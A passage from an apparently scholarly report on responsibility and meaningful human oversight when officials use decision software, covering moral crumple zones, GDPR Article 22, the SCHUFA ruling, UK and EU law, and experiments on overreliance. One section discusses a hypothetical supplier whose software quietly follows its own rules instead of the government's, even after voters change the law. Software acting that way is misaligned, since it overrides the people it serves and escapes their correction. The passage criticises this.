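| Supplier | Hardly responsible, because it disclosed the problem and offered a correction. | Partly responsible, because it made a serious limit hard to find. Its share would grow if it had hidden the limit. |
| Minister | Responsible for a policy that she knew would prevent checks. | Not to blame for what officials kept from her, unless she should have asked. She must still explain the error to parliament and have it corrected. |

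These judgements depend on the facts of the invented case. The supplier would bear much more responsibility for the induced refusal if it had demanded an excessive price for the correction because the agency could not afford to leave. Shares of responsibility need not add up to a fixed total, so the manager's fault does not reduce the caseworker's, just as a person who ignores a fire alarm is no less careless because someone else ignores it too.

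The minister's position shows that a person can owe an explanation without deserving blame. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, connect this to the "public service bargain", an idea they take from Hood and Lodge. Civil servants accept limits on their discretion and in return get little or no blame for decisions that comply with the rules. The public can accept this bargain only if someone who answers to elected politicians is ultimately responsible. Schmitz and Bryson want such a person to be responsible for suppliers and consultants too. In the example, the minister would have to get the supplier's explanation and pass it on, even though the taxi driver has no contract with the supplier.

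Adensamer and colleagues offer an online questionnaire, VerA, for finding gaps in responsibility before a wrong decision occurs. An organisation enters who performs each task, who must deal with problems and who has the authority to make changes. If the agency held the caseworker responsible for the tool's errors without letting her change how staff use it, VerA would flag the mismatch. It also flags tasks assigned to nobody, which can leave what Adensamer and colleagues call a "responsibility vacuum". They discussed the questionnaire with experts, but the pandemic prevented their planned case studies, so its effect in a real agency is unknown.

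### Moral crumple zones

In practice, people may not assign blame according to the shares in the table. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people often blame the nearest human operator for a failure she had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish calls the operator a moral crumple zone because she absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

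One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. They had no direct indicator of the water level and had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had not shut down the reactor. Yet a headline two weeks later blamed the accident primarily on human error, and a presidential commission wrote that it would have been minor "except for human failures".

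Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that their mistakes received most of the attention when other people had created the conditions for them. The caseworker who refuses the taxi driver could be in the same position, because her name appears on the letter without any mention of the manager's target.

In the best-known scandals in public administration, blame has tended to reach beyond the person who signed the decision. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair, and Australia's anti-corruption commission found two people corrupt over Robodebt, a senior official and a manager. But those affairs involved thousands of families and long inquiries. A single wrong refusal will rarely lead anyone to investigate beyond the person who signed it.

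### Moral buffers

Cummings argues that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer", which lets its users distance themselves from the harm they do. They may feel that the machine is in charge, or treat it as another member of the group and leave part of the responsibility to it. Cummings sees the interface as one possible route to moral disengagement, psychologist Albert Bandura's term for how people switch off their own moral standards to do something reprehensible.

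She presents the buffer as a possibility that designers should consider, and her main examples are weapons that soldiers can fire from more than 1,000 miles away. An official who refuses benefits is also far from the consequences, but so was an official who refused them by letter before computers. Studies of the buffer therefore need to separate the effect of the software from the effect of distance.

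Cummings cites one experiment that suggests a remedy. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their strategies and results. These participants made fewer errors of omission and commission, and performed better overall. The result fits the idea that people check less when they feel less answerable, although the experiment did not show that the automation had made people feel less answerable.

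The official can be a crumple zone and have a moral buffer at the same time. She may sign the refusal without much thought because the software recommended it, and then find that others hold her responsible. This combination would be especially bad because blame she does not expect does not make her careful.

### Ethics sinks

Responsibility can also be lost because people wrongly treat software as a moral agent. Schmitz and Bryson call a structure in which this happens an "ethics sink". If the agency tells the taxi driver that "the system decided", it presents the software as responsible and hides the fact that no person has accepted responsibility. Schmitz and Bryson argue that software cannot bear responsibility, because penalties cannot reliably deter it. An operator can delete its memory or change what it responds to at any time.

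They reject the view that ethics sinks are an inevitable result of using AI. An agency chooses whether to keep records, whom to put in charge and which products to buy, and they call a design that permits an ethics sink "evidently negligent". They argue that the people an agency holds accountable must have room to decide as well as something to lose, and that a person who serves as a moral crumple zone has no such room.

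Schmitz and Bryson's argument is convincing about records and lines of responsibility but less convincing about checking. They say that officials can always verify whether a system works correctly in its context, even if nobody understands its internal mechanism. In their example, software highlights the disputed points in two documents and a person confirms that it found the right ones. But a caseworker cannot confirm a 20% risk of fraud by reading one file, and she has to read the whole transcript to find out whether a summary left something out. Such checks are possible, but they may require outcome data or take so long that the tool saves no time. An agency that provides neither the data nor the time has still made a design choice, and Schmitz and Bryson would then conclude that it should not use the tool for that task.

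### Whether AI support makes people feel less responsible

Faas and colleagues tested how a person's sense of responsibility changes as software narrows her options. They had 274 people each watch ten videos of a delivery drone getting into difficulty. The screen listed six actions, and a simulated AI system made six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. Participants had seven seconds to choose one of the available actions or reject them all. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

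Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, who did not clearly differ from one another. Participants with one action also thought they had contributed less to the crash and known less about it, which matches the two conditions of responsibility. But they did not hold the developer more responsible.

People who worked with the AI system and still had a choice felt about as responsible as those whose options it had not restricted, so the result does not support a general moral buffer. It suggests that losing the choice matters more than the presence of AI. But participants made better decisions only when the system restricted them to one action, so the design that prevented the most crashes also reduced their sense of responsibility.

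Participants with one action could not save the drone by rejecting it, and they rejected it in only about 3% of their decisions. An official who rejects the only recommendation on her screen can still decide the case herself if she has the time. If she doesn't, her right to reject resembles what Faas and colleagues call a "pseudo-choice". They warn that designers might add such choices to make people feel responsible without giving them any influence on the outcome.

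*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding that seems to contradict the moral buffer. In four studies, about 1,800 participants in total read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting loan applicants in a discriminatory way. The team paired a human with either an AI system or a second human, and the descriptions did not say which member was at fault.

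| Whose responsibility participants rated (scale of 0 to 100) | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Their own, first study | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Their own, fourth study | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Another person's, fourth study | 64.1 | 55.1 |

People held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI system, even when they were judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that this is because people see AI as bound by its instructions and the human as able to act differently. The effect was consistent across the studies, but the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance, and participants only imagined the mistake.

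Neither Nyilasy and colleagues nor Faas and colleagues included people who decided without a teammate or support, so their comparison also differs from the one Cummings has in mind. An official might feel more responsible with an AI system than with a colleague, but less responsible than if she had worked alone. Adensamer and colleagues also cite a laboratory study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, which suggests that people can shift blame for a bad result more easily after delegating a task to a machine than after delegating it to a person. Delegating a whole task may therefore affect responsibility differently from sharing it.

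Outsiders seem to distinguish only slightly between AI and human advice when they assign responsibility. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser on a scale where 50 meant equal shares and higher numbers meant more for the adviser. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI adviser. The decision-maker kept most of the responsibility in both cases, and slightly more after following AI. Participants did not punish the decision-maker less for following a human. This offers some support for Elish, because advice from a machine did not shield the person who followed it.

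Feeling responsible may not make people check more carefully. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars. Respondents generally accepted responsibility for operating the car, but those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay alert enough to take over. The study did not involve officials, but an agency that asks staff to declare that they take responsibility for every decision should not expect the declaration to change how they read the files.

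### When the supplier's rules are better

Loi and Spielkamp also ask what is wrong with an unexamined decision when the decision is good. They imagine a company that supplies a government with software for important decisions about citizens. Its chief executive is a more sensitive social thinker than anyone in the government, and she has the software follow sounder principles than the ones the government asked for. Officials don't know this. The community ends up better off than if the software had followed the government's instructions.

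Loi and Spielkamp compare this to an undemocratic government that happens to serve its people better than a democratic one would. They call the arrangement a benign form of technocracy, or rule by experts. In their view, citizens are entitled to hold a democratic government to account whether or not doing so improves its decisions.

One can object that voters never controlled such details. Hardly any voters have a view on how a benefits office should treat a taxi driver's uneven income, and people who need rent support care more about receiving it than about who wrote the rule. Loi and Spielkamp accept that their principle may seem unpersuasive if the public lacks the interest or skill to take part in debates about technology.

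The objection is correct that voters do not choose the details, but they did not choose them before software either. Schmitz and Bryson draw on a long line of research holding that no law can cover every case, so civil servants must interpret vague rules and fill the gaps. If this were incompatible with self-government, no modern state would be democratic. Loi and Spielkamp's argument therefore has to require that voters can change the rules through the people they elect, not that voters approve each rule.

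Suppose the law requires officials to refuse benefit when a claimant's income is unclear, but the wise supplier's software quietly decides these cases in the claimant's favour. A party campaigns for an even stricter rule, wins the election and changes the law, but the software goes on as before. Many people may be glad, but the voters' decision has had no effect, and nobody in government can tell them why. If a civil servant ignored the new law, a superior could question her and order her to apply it.

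Someone who cares only about results could accept all this and still prefer to let the supplier decide. But he would need to know that the supplier's rules are better, and nobody can compare rules that the government does not know exist. He would also have to trust that the supplier's next chief executive will be as wise. Schmitz and Bryson add that civil servants with different moral outlooks correct one another's mistakes, which is harder when the same software guides every decision. These practical reasons for public control would lose their force if the supplier's rules were reliably better and everyone could see it.

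But in that case the government could adopt the rules openly. The minister could explain them to parliament, and the next government could repeal them. The taxi driver would receive the same benefit as before, and citizens would have a say in whether the next claimant does. The democratic argument therefore counts against governing people by rules that no elected government has knowingly accepted, not against taking good ideas from a company. It applies most strongly to choices such as whom to give the benefit of the doubt, and hardly at all to the order in which a screen lists the files. Officials can find and adopt such rules only if somebody examines the software on the public's behalf. Loi and Spielkamp allow auditors to do this, provided that the law entitles the auditors to truthful answers and holds them accountable.

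## Legal tests of whether a person really decided

Many legal safeguards apply only when a machine makes a decision by itself. An agency may therefore be able to avoid them by having an official approve each of the machine's recommendations, even if she never opens the case file. Legislators, courts and regulators have tried to prevent this by defining how much a person must do before a decision counts as hers.

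According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a French law of January 1978 barred courts from basing decisions that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. An EU directive of 1995 extended the idea to other decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, kept it.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU's Court of Justice treats the right as a prohibition in principle, so nobody has to invoke it.

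The prohibition has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Public agencies will usually need the exception for legal authorisation. The authorising law must include suitable measures to protect people, but Article 22 does not specify them. Article 22 guarantees the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision only under the other two exceptions. The regulation's preamble recommends these rights in every case, together with an explanation of the decision.

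The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes far more decisions than the exceptions do. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes uses of public-sector algorithms. Article 22 would not cover these uses if read literally. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, makes a similar criticism of the rights to information that depend on Article 22.

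Regulators do not read it literally. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities before the GDPR took effect, wrote that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". An agency has to show that the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and that she considers all the relevant information. The competence requirement addresses acceptance through ignorance. The authority requirement covers only the crudest form of inducement, a rule that forbids overrides. A reviewer with an impossible target formally has authority, but she will probably fail the requirement to consider all the relevant information.

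The Dutch regulator applied Article 22 to Uber in a decision published in October 2026. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how the company automatically blocked drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers gave them low ratings. According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, the regulator accepted that Uber could use human review but required the review to be effective and able to change the outcome. Uber has appealed. The case involved a private company with no effective review, so it offers only indirect guidance for a public agency whose officials sign every decision in seconds.

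### When a score is itself the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a different approach and asked what the recipient of a score does with it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

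The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score's logic, and the lender could not explain it because it did not have the information. The applicant rejected by Loi and Spielkamp's personnel officer faces much the same gap.

The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract (ruling reproduced by the law firm Michalsons). The judges relied on the German court's description of the facts (Verfassungsblog, 2023). According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal, and this mattered more than whether a bank employee took part. The case then returned to Germany, where the court had to decide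 whether national law authorised the scoring.

To fall outside this test, an agency would have to show that its officials' decisions do not depend heavily on the score. Their reasons for relying on it make no difference, so the test can cover both induced acceptance and acceptance through ignorance. It could also cover justified trust in an accurate tool. An official who reads every file and independently agrees with nearly every score should not count as drawing strongly on it, but her follow rate would look the same as that of an official who does.

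How the ruling applies to public bodies is less certain, because a benefit is not a contract and an agency may run its own software instead of receiving scores from a company. The argument about a gap applies equally when an agency relies on a supplier's secret model. If the agency built the model itself, it already has the information and makes the decision, so a court might ask only whether the official's review was meaningful.

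If a decision is classified as automated, the person affected also has a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. According to Rijo, the CJEU ruled in another case in February 2025 that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied. An organisation that claims a trade secret must put that claim to a regulator or court rather than simply refuse to answer. The explanation could give the person affected facts that even the caseworker lacks, but it would usually come after the caseworker has made the decision.

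### The UK's definition of meaningful involvement

The UK wrote the regulators' interpretation into law with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, even if a person signed it.

The same Act made the consequences milder, a change that Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Agencies can now automate significant decisions more freely, although stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must inform people and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The ICO, the UK regulator, calls this "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on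 draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations*. Protection therefore depends more on people being able to challenge decisions, which recipients of Robodebt notices often could not do.

The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The old rules therefore still apply to decisions the Home Office had made with IPIC before Privacy International complained in August 2025.

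Separate provisions in the *Data Protection Act 2018* cover law enforcement. They use the same definition but apply only to decisions with adverse effects. An agency can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but only if it soon reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement. Ministers can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that define meaningful involvement. They could require a thorough review or accept a very brief one.

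The most detailed test is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which is draft guidance. Under the draft, a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when she can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take the relevant data into account.

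The reviewer should check every decision, because spot checks would leave some people with decisions that nobody had reviewed. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement. The agency should record what the reviewer did and consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, finances or reliability.

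The training requirement addresses ignorance directly. The criteria do not mention targets, deadlines or fear of blame, so they cover inducement mainly when it stops the reviewer from considering the data. A reviewer who reads the file and recognises an error, but accepts the recommendation because her manager penalises overrides, has considered the data and has formal authority to reject the recommendation. The draft covers her case only if "authority" means power that she can use without being penalised.

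The ICO says that software does not make a decision when it merely applies a rule that a person has already set, such as a business's rule that it accepts only certain payment cards. But a rule can also determine whether someone owes money. In Robodebt, officials wrote an averaging formula and software applied it to each person's income. An agency with a similar scheme in the UK could argue that people made the decision when they wrote the formula. A claimant could reply that the software evaluated his personal information, which is how the ICO describes an automated decision. The claimant has the better argument, because the formula produced a conclusion about his honesty that nobody had checked.

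The ICO published its draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May. The ICO expected to publish a final version in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, but its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. The code is not expected to take effect before 2027. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

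### The EU AI Act and Canada's directive

The duties in the EU's AI Act apply whether or not a decision is solely automated. Its rules for high-risk systems cover software that public authorities use to assess claims for essential benefits, including software that only supports an official. Article 14 requires the companies that provide such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias and override the system's output. Article 26 requires an agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

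Article 14 mainly addresses acceptance through ignorance. Article 26 could also cover induced acceptance if "support" includes enough time to check a case, but it sets no minimum time. These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems such as benefits tools and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

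Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets duties for federal agencies according to a decision's impact. In the version Green quoted in 2021, decisions with a high or very high impact required "specific human intervention points", and a human had to make the final decision. An agency could meet this requirement by showing where its officials intervene and that one of them decides. The requirement does not by itself address acceptance through ignorance or induced acceptance, because an official can make the final decision without understanding the recommendation or having time to check it.

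### A caseworker who accepts 98% of recommendations

A hypothetical caseworker decides housing benefit claims using software that recommends granting or refusing each one. She may reject any recommendation. She accepts 980 of 1,000 recommendations, taking less than a minute over each.

A court would need separate follow rates for refusals and grants, because her overall rate of 98% does not show whether she draws strongly on the tool when it recommends a refusal. If the tool recommends refusing 100 claims and all 20 of her overrides turn refusals into grants, she follows only 80% of the recommended refusals. If all 20 turn grants into refusals, she follows every recommended refusal, which is much closer to the SCHUFA case.

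The time she spends is harder for the agency to explain. A minute may be enough to confirm that a claimant lives outside the district, but not to read his tenancy agreement and six months of bank statements.

| Test | What helps the agency | What counts against it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, read literally | She signs every decision | Nothing | Not automated |
| Article 22, as the Working Party reads it | She can reject recommendations and sometimes does | She has no time to consider a complex file | Automated, except in simple cases |
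| SCHUFA, if it applies to the agency | Overrides of recommended refusals | Following nearly all recommended refusals | Depends on how she treats refusals |
| UK law, as the ICO's draft reads it | Her authority and any training | She does not consider the relevant data in every case | Automated wherever she skipped the review |
| EU AI Act, once the duties apply | Her authority and any training | Too little support to oversee the tool | Possible breach, whether or not the decision is automated |
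| Canada's 2021 wording | She makes the final decision | Nothing in the wording quoted by Green | Meets the requirement |

These results are predictions, and a court could weigh the facts differently. The agency would be in a weak position if it kept no records, because the GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with its principles. A log of how long each file was open would be better evidence than the caseworker's declaration that she considered everything.

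Most of the tests would give the same result whether an official hurries because of a target or because she wrongly believes that the tool never errs. This is reasonable for the claimant, since nobody has properly considered his case either way. But if she is found not to have really decided, the agency would not know from that result whether to change the target or train her.

It would not necessarily give the claimant his benefit either. In the EU, the agency would need a law that authorised the automated decision. In the UK, it would usually have to provide the safeguards, and he could then ask a person to review the decision.

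### Green's objections to human oversight policies

Green doubts that better definitions would solve the problem. He examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on risk assessment in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required oversight to be meaningful. He found the documents by searching for recent laws and following up academic and press reports, so the counts describe only his collection, not all such policies worldwide.

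His main objection is that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that these policies require. He cites research in which London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. In other studies, explanations of an algorithm's output led people to trust it more even when it was wrong. He also finds it ironic that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to identify its bad predictions.

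The evidence is more mixed than this objection suggests. Green acknowledges one exception, the hotline workers in Allegheny County, and the later study of default judgments provides another. People can therefore oversee some tools, but little evidence supports basing a law on the assumption that they can oversee every tool.

Green also objects that oversight policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and shift blame to frontline staff. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics questioned it, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that a person would review. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

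Green's main legal example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that may not change any is useless. The contradiction is only partial, since a score could tip a close case without determining the outcome in every case. But Green is right that the court relied on judges to limit the score's influence without evidence that they could.

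His criticism of override rates applies to the imagined caseworker. Regulators have warned that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. An agency could respond by telling her to override the software more often. If she overrode an accurate tool at random, she would appear more independent but make more mistakes.

### Justifying a system before adopting it

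Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before anyone relies on an official to correct it. In the first of his proposal's two stages, the agency would write a report explaining why the algorithm is suitable for the decision. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be off limits however accurate the software became. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

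If a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most or all of the work. In the remaining cases, people should decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them. The agency would therefore test how people use the tool, first with members of the public and then with its own practitioners, and keep monitoring the practitioners after adopting it.

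In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments there must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the council discusses it in public before voting.

This would make the agency responsible for addressing induced acceptance and acceptance through ignorance before they harmed anyone. If tests showed that caseworkers missed most errors under the planned workload, the agency would have to change the workload or give up the tool. But the tests would have to reproduce that workload, which experiments rarely do.

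Public approval also depends on an honest report. Australian ministers approved the Robodebt proposal without learning that it relied on averaging. Publication would have given outsiders a chance to notice the averaging only if the report had described the calculation. Smaller agencies may also lack the money and expertise for experiments. They could share results for the same product, though workloads and cases differ between agencies.

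### The case for keeping the reviewer

Green does not want to leave the decision to software, and there are good reasons to keep a human reviewer. She can notice facts the designers did not anticipate. If a self-employed taxi driver's income looks suspicious only because he was in hospital for two months, a caseworker who reads his file can see this even if the tool has no field for it. She can do so before he loses his benefit, whereas an appeal may come after he has fallen behind on his rent.

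Many people never appeal. If an agency replaced its caseworkers with a right to human intervention on request, nobody would look at the case of a claimant who did not understand his letter or was afraid to complain. A reviewer protects him even if he does nothing. Because she sees many cases, she can also report a pattern that each claimant would take for bad luck.

The caseworker who spends less than a minute on each file provides none of these benefits, and her signature makes matters worse by hiding this. The agency could give her the time and knowledge to review the claims, or acknowledge that the software decides them and meet the legal requirements for automated decisions. If the law does not allow the agency to automate these decisions, only the first option is available.

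## Measures meant to restore scrutiny, and the evidence for them

An official needs both time and knowledge to review a recommendation, and having one does not make up for lacking the other. The caseworker who wrongly refused the taxi driver's housing benefit lacked time in one version of the story and knowledge in the other. More time could have helped her in the first version but not in the second.

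*Show me the evidence* (2026), which examines AI support for fact-checking, sorts most measures against overreliance into those that encourage people to weigh the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Neither kind changes how many cases a manager expects staff to finish in a day. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats human oversight as a matter of organisational design before interface design, and its remedies include a workload that leaves time to deliberate.

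### Removing the pressure to accept

When officials have to give reasons only for rejecting a recommendation, accepting it takes less work. An agency can remove this difference by dropping the requirement or by requiring reasons for acceptances too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends the second option, and an experiment with students suggests that written reasons can improve decisions.

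*Think Before You Accept* (2026) gave each student eight suggestions from a language model, some sound and some flawed, for revising a piece of writing. One group only chose which suggestions to use, while the other also had to write justifications. Writing justifications cut the odds of accepting a flawed suggestion by about 73%. If half the students would otherwise have accepted such a suggestion, only about a fifth would accept it when they had to write a justification. Acceptance of sound suggestions did not clearly change (odds ratio 1.49, confidence interval 0.74 to 3.01). Even so, in 16% of the responses with justifications, students accepted all eight suggestions.

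A student can write careful reasons for eight suggestions, but an official with 30 cases a day may paste the same sentence into every file. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a stricter record, which states what would have led to a different choice. A caseworker might write that she accepted a refusal because the tenancy had ended in March, and that a renewed lease would have changed her mind. A colleague could then check the file for the end date and any renewal. Lumbroso's examples come mostly from his own software projects, so they do not show whether caseworkers would write such reasons carefully.

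Written reasons for every case also take time away from reading the files. To protect time for review, an agency has to lower its targets. If a claim takes 15 minutes to handle without a check and the check takes another 10, an official can handle 18 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day instead of 30. Research on attention and workload suggests that lower targets would help, but they would not enable an official to recognise an error she does not understand, such as the conceptual errors in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues.

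An agency can also promise not to penalise overrides that were justified by what the official knew when she made the decision. If the promise depends instead on how the case turns out, she still takes a risk whenever she departs from the tool. The Fribourg experiment, in which caseworkers apparently changed their priorities to avoid looking careless, suggests that this kind of fear can influence decisions. Removing it makes an official freer to reject advice she already doubts, but it does not give her a reason to look for errors.

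Most of these measures concern what happens when an official rejects a recommendation. To find the wrong recommendations that officials accept, an agency has to re-examine some accepted cases. Suppose officials accept 950 of 1,000 recommendations. A second caseworker decides 100 of the accepted cases again, without seeing the recommendation or the earlier decision, and finds eight errors. That suggests about 76 errors among all the accepted cases, although with a sample of this size the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 145. If 24 of the 50 overrides also turn out to have corrected an error, then about 100 of the tool's recommendations were wrong and officials accepted roughly three-quarters of those.

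Sampling is better at measuring overreliance than at deterring it. In the earlier model of when checking is worth the official's time, a one-in-ten chance of having to spend two hours explaining a wrong acceptance would raise the expected gain from checking to about 2.3 minutes, up from 1.8, but the check would still take ten minutes.

### Telling officials where a tool fails

An overall error rate does little to help an official decide which cases to check. Suppose a tool is wrong in 6% of all claims but in 30% of claims from self-employed people, who make up a tenth of applicants. That group then accounts for half of the tool's errors. A caseworker with time to check ten claims in every 100 would find, on average, three wrong recommendations if she checked the self-employed applicants, but fewer than one if she chose claims at random. A notice that gives the error rate for each type of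 applicant would therefore help her far more than the overall figure.

Some tools report their confidence in a particular suggestion, a figure they generate themselves rather than one based on a count of their past errors. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested such a statement. People who saw it beside an explanation whenever the AI was uncertain did not perform significantly better than people who saw only the explanation.

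Explanations have had mixed results. Lumbroso summarises an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Later work by some of the same researchers found the same effect for displays that show how much each factor contributed to a recommendation, but explanations that used comparable examples improved decisions. Lumbroso also reports that Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People distinguished better between them when they had a source to check or noticed an inconsistency.

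Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason for the difference. They argue that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against the benefit of a right answer. In their experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard to do unaided. When the explanations were hard to understand, people used them less and relied more on the AI's wrong answers. A bonus for correct work also reduced overreliance, unlike the small one that Beck and colleagues offered.

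An explanation is useful to a caseworker if it makes the check shorter. If the screen shows "irregular income: 40% of score", she knows why the tool flagged a taxi driver but has nothing to verify. If it instead shows that his earnings stopped for two months and links to the bank statement, she can look at the dates and ask what happened. Neither explanation would alert her to evidence the tool never used, such as a hospital letter.

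Training could cover such gaps by showing officials real cases that the tool got wrong and explaining why. The explanation is probably essential, since seeing errors early on did not make participants in the emissions experiment better at catching later ones. Officials also need new training whenever an update changes the mistakes the tool makes. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which making doctors stop and think about the case in front of them improved accuracy more than teaching them about common reasoning errors. An agency might therefore do better to show a warning on the relevant claims than to rely on past training.

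### Making officials think before they accept

Designers call measures of this kind cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to safety-critical fields such as medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with 199 online participants in the United States. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. In one version, participants decided before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button.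 The researchers compared these versions with two that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with working without AI.

| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct across all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |

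Forced thinking clearly reduced overreliance on this choice, but it offset less than half of the harm from wrong suggestions and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants in the forced-thinking designs were correct in about 67% of cases, compared with 72% for the others, so they seem to have lost the benefit of some good advice. None of the three designs did significantly better than the other two. The experiment therefore supports forced thinking in general, but does not show how much of the improvement comes from deciding first.

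The benefit was also larger for participants who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, they got both the ingredient and its replacement right 11% of the time, up from 2%. The other participants went from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people like the most effective designs least, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on overreliance. Participants found the forced-thinking designs more complex. However, their average willingness to use the system often was 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for the simpler designs, and this difference could be due to chance. The conclusion depends mainly on a correlation between liking or trusting the system more and doing worse when it was wrong. Dislike matters in an office because staff who find a step tedious may learn to get through it without thinking, for instance by entering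 a placeholder decision to make the recommendation appear.

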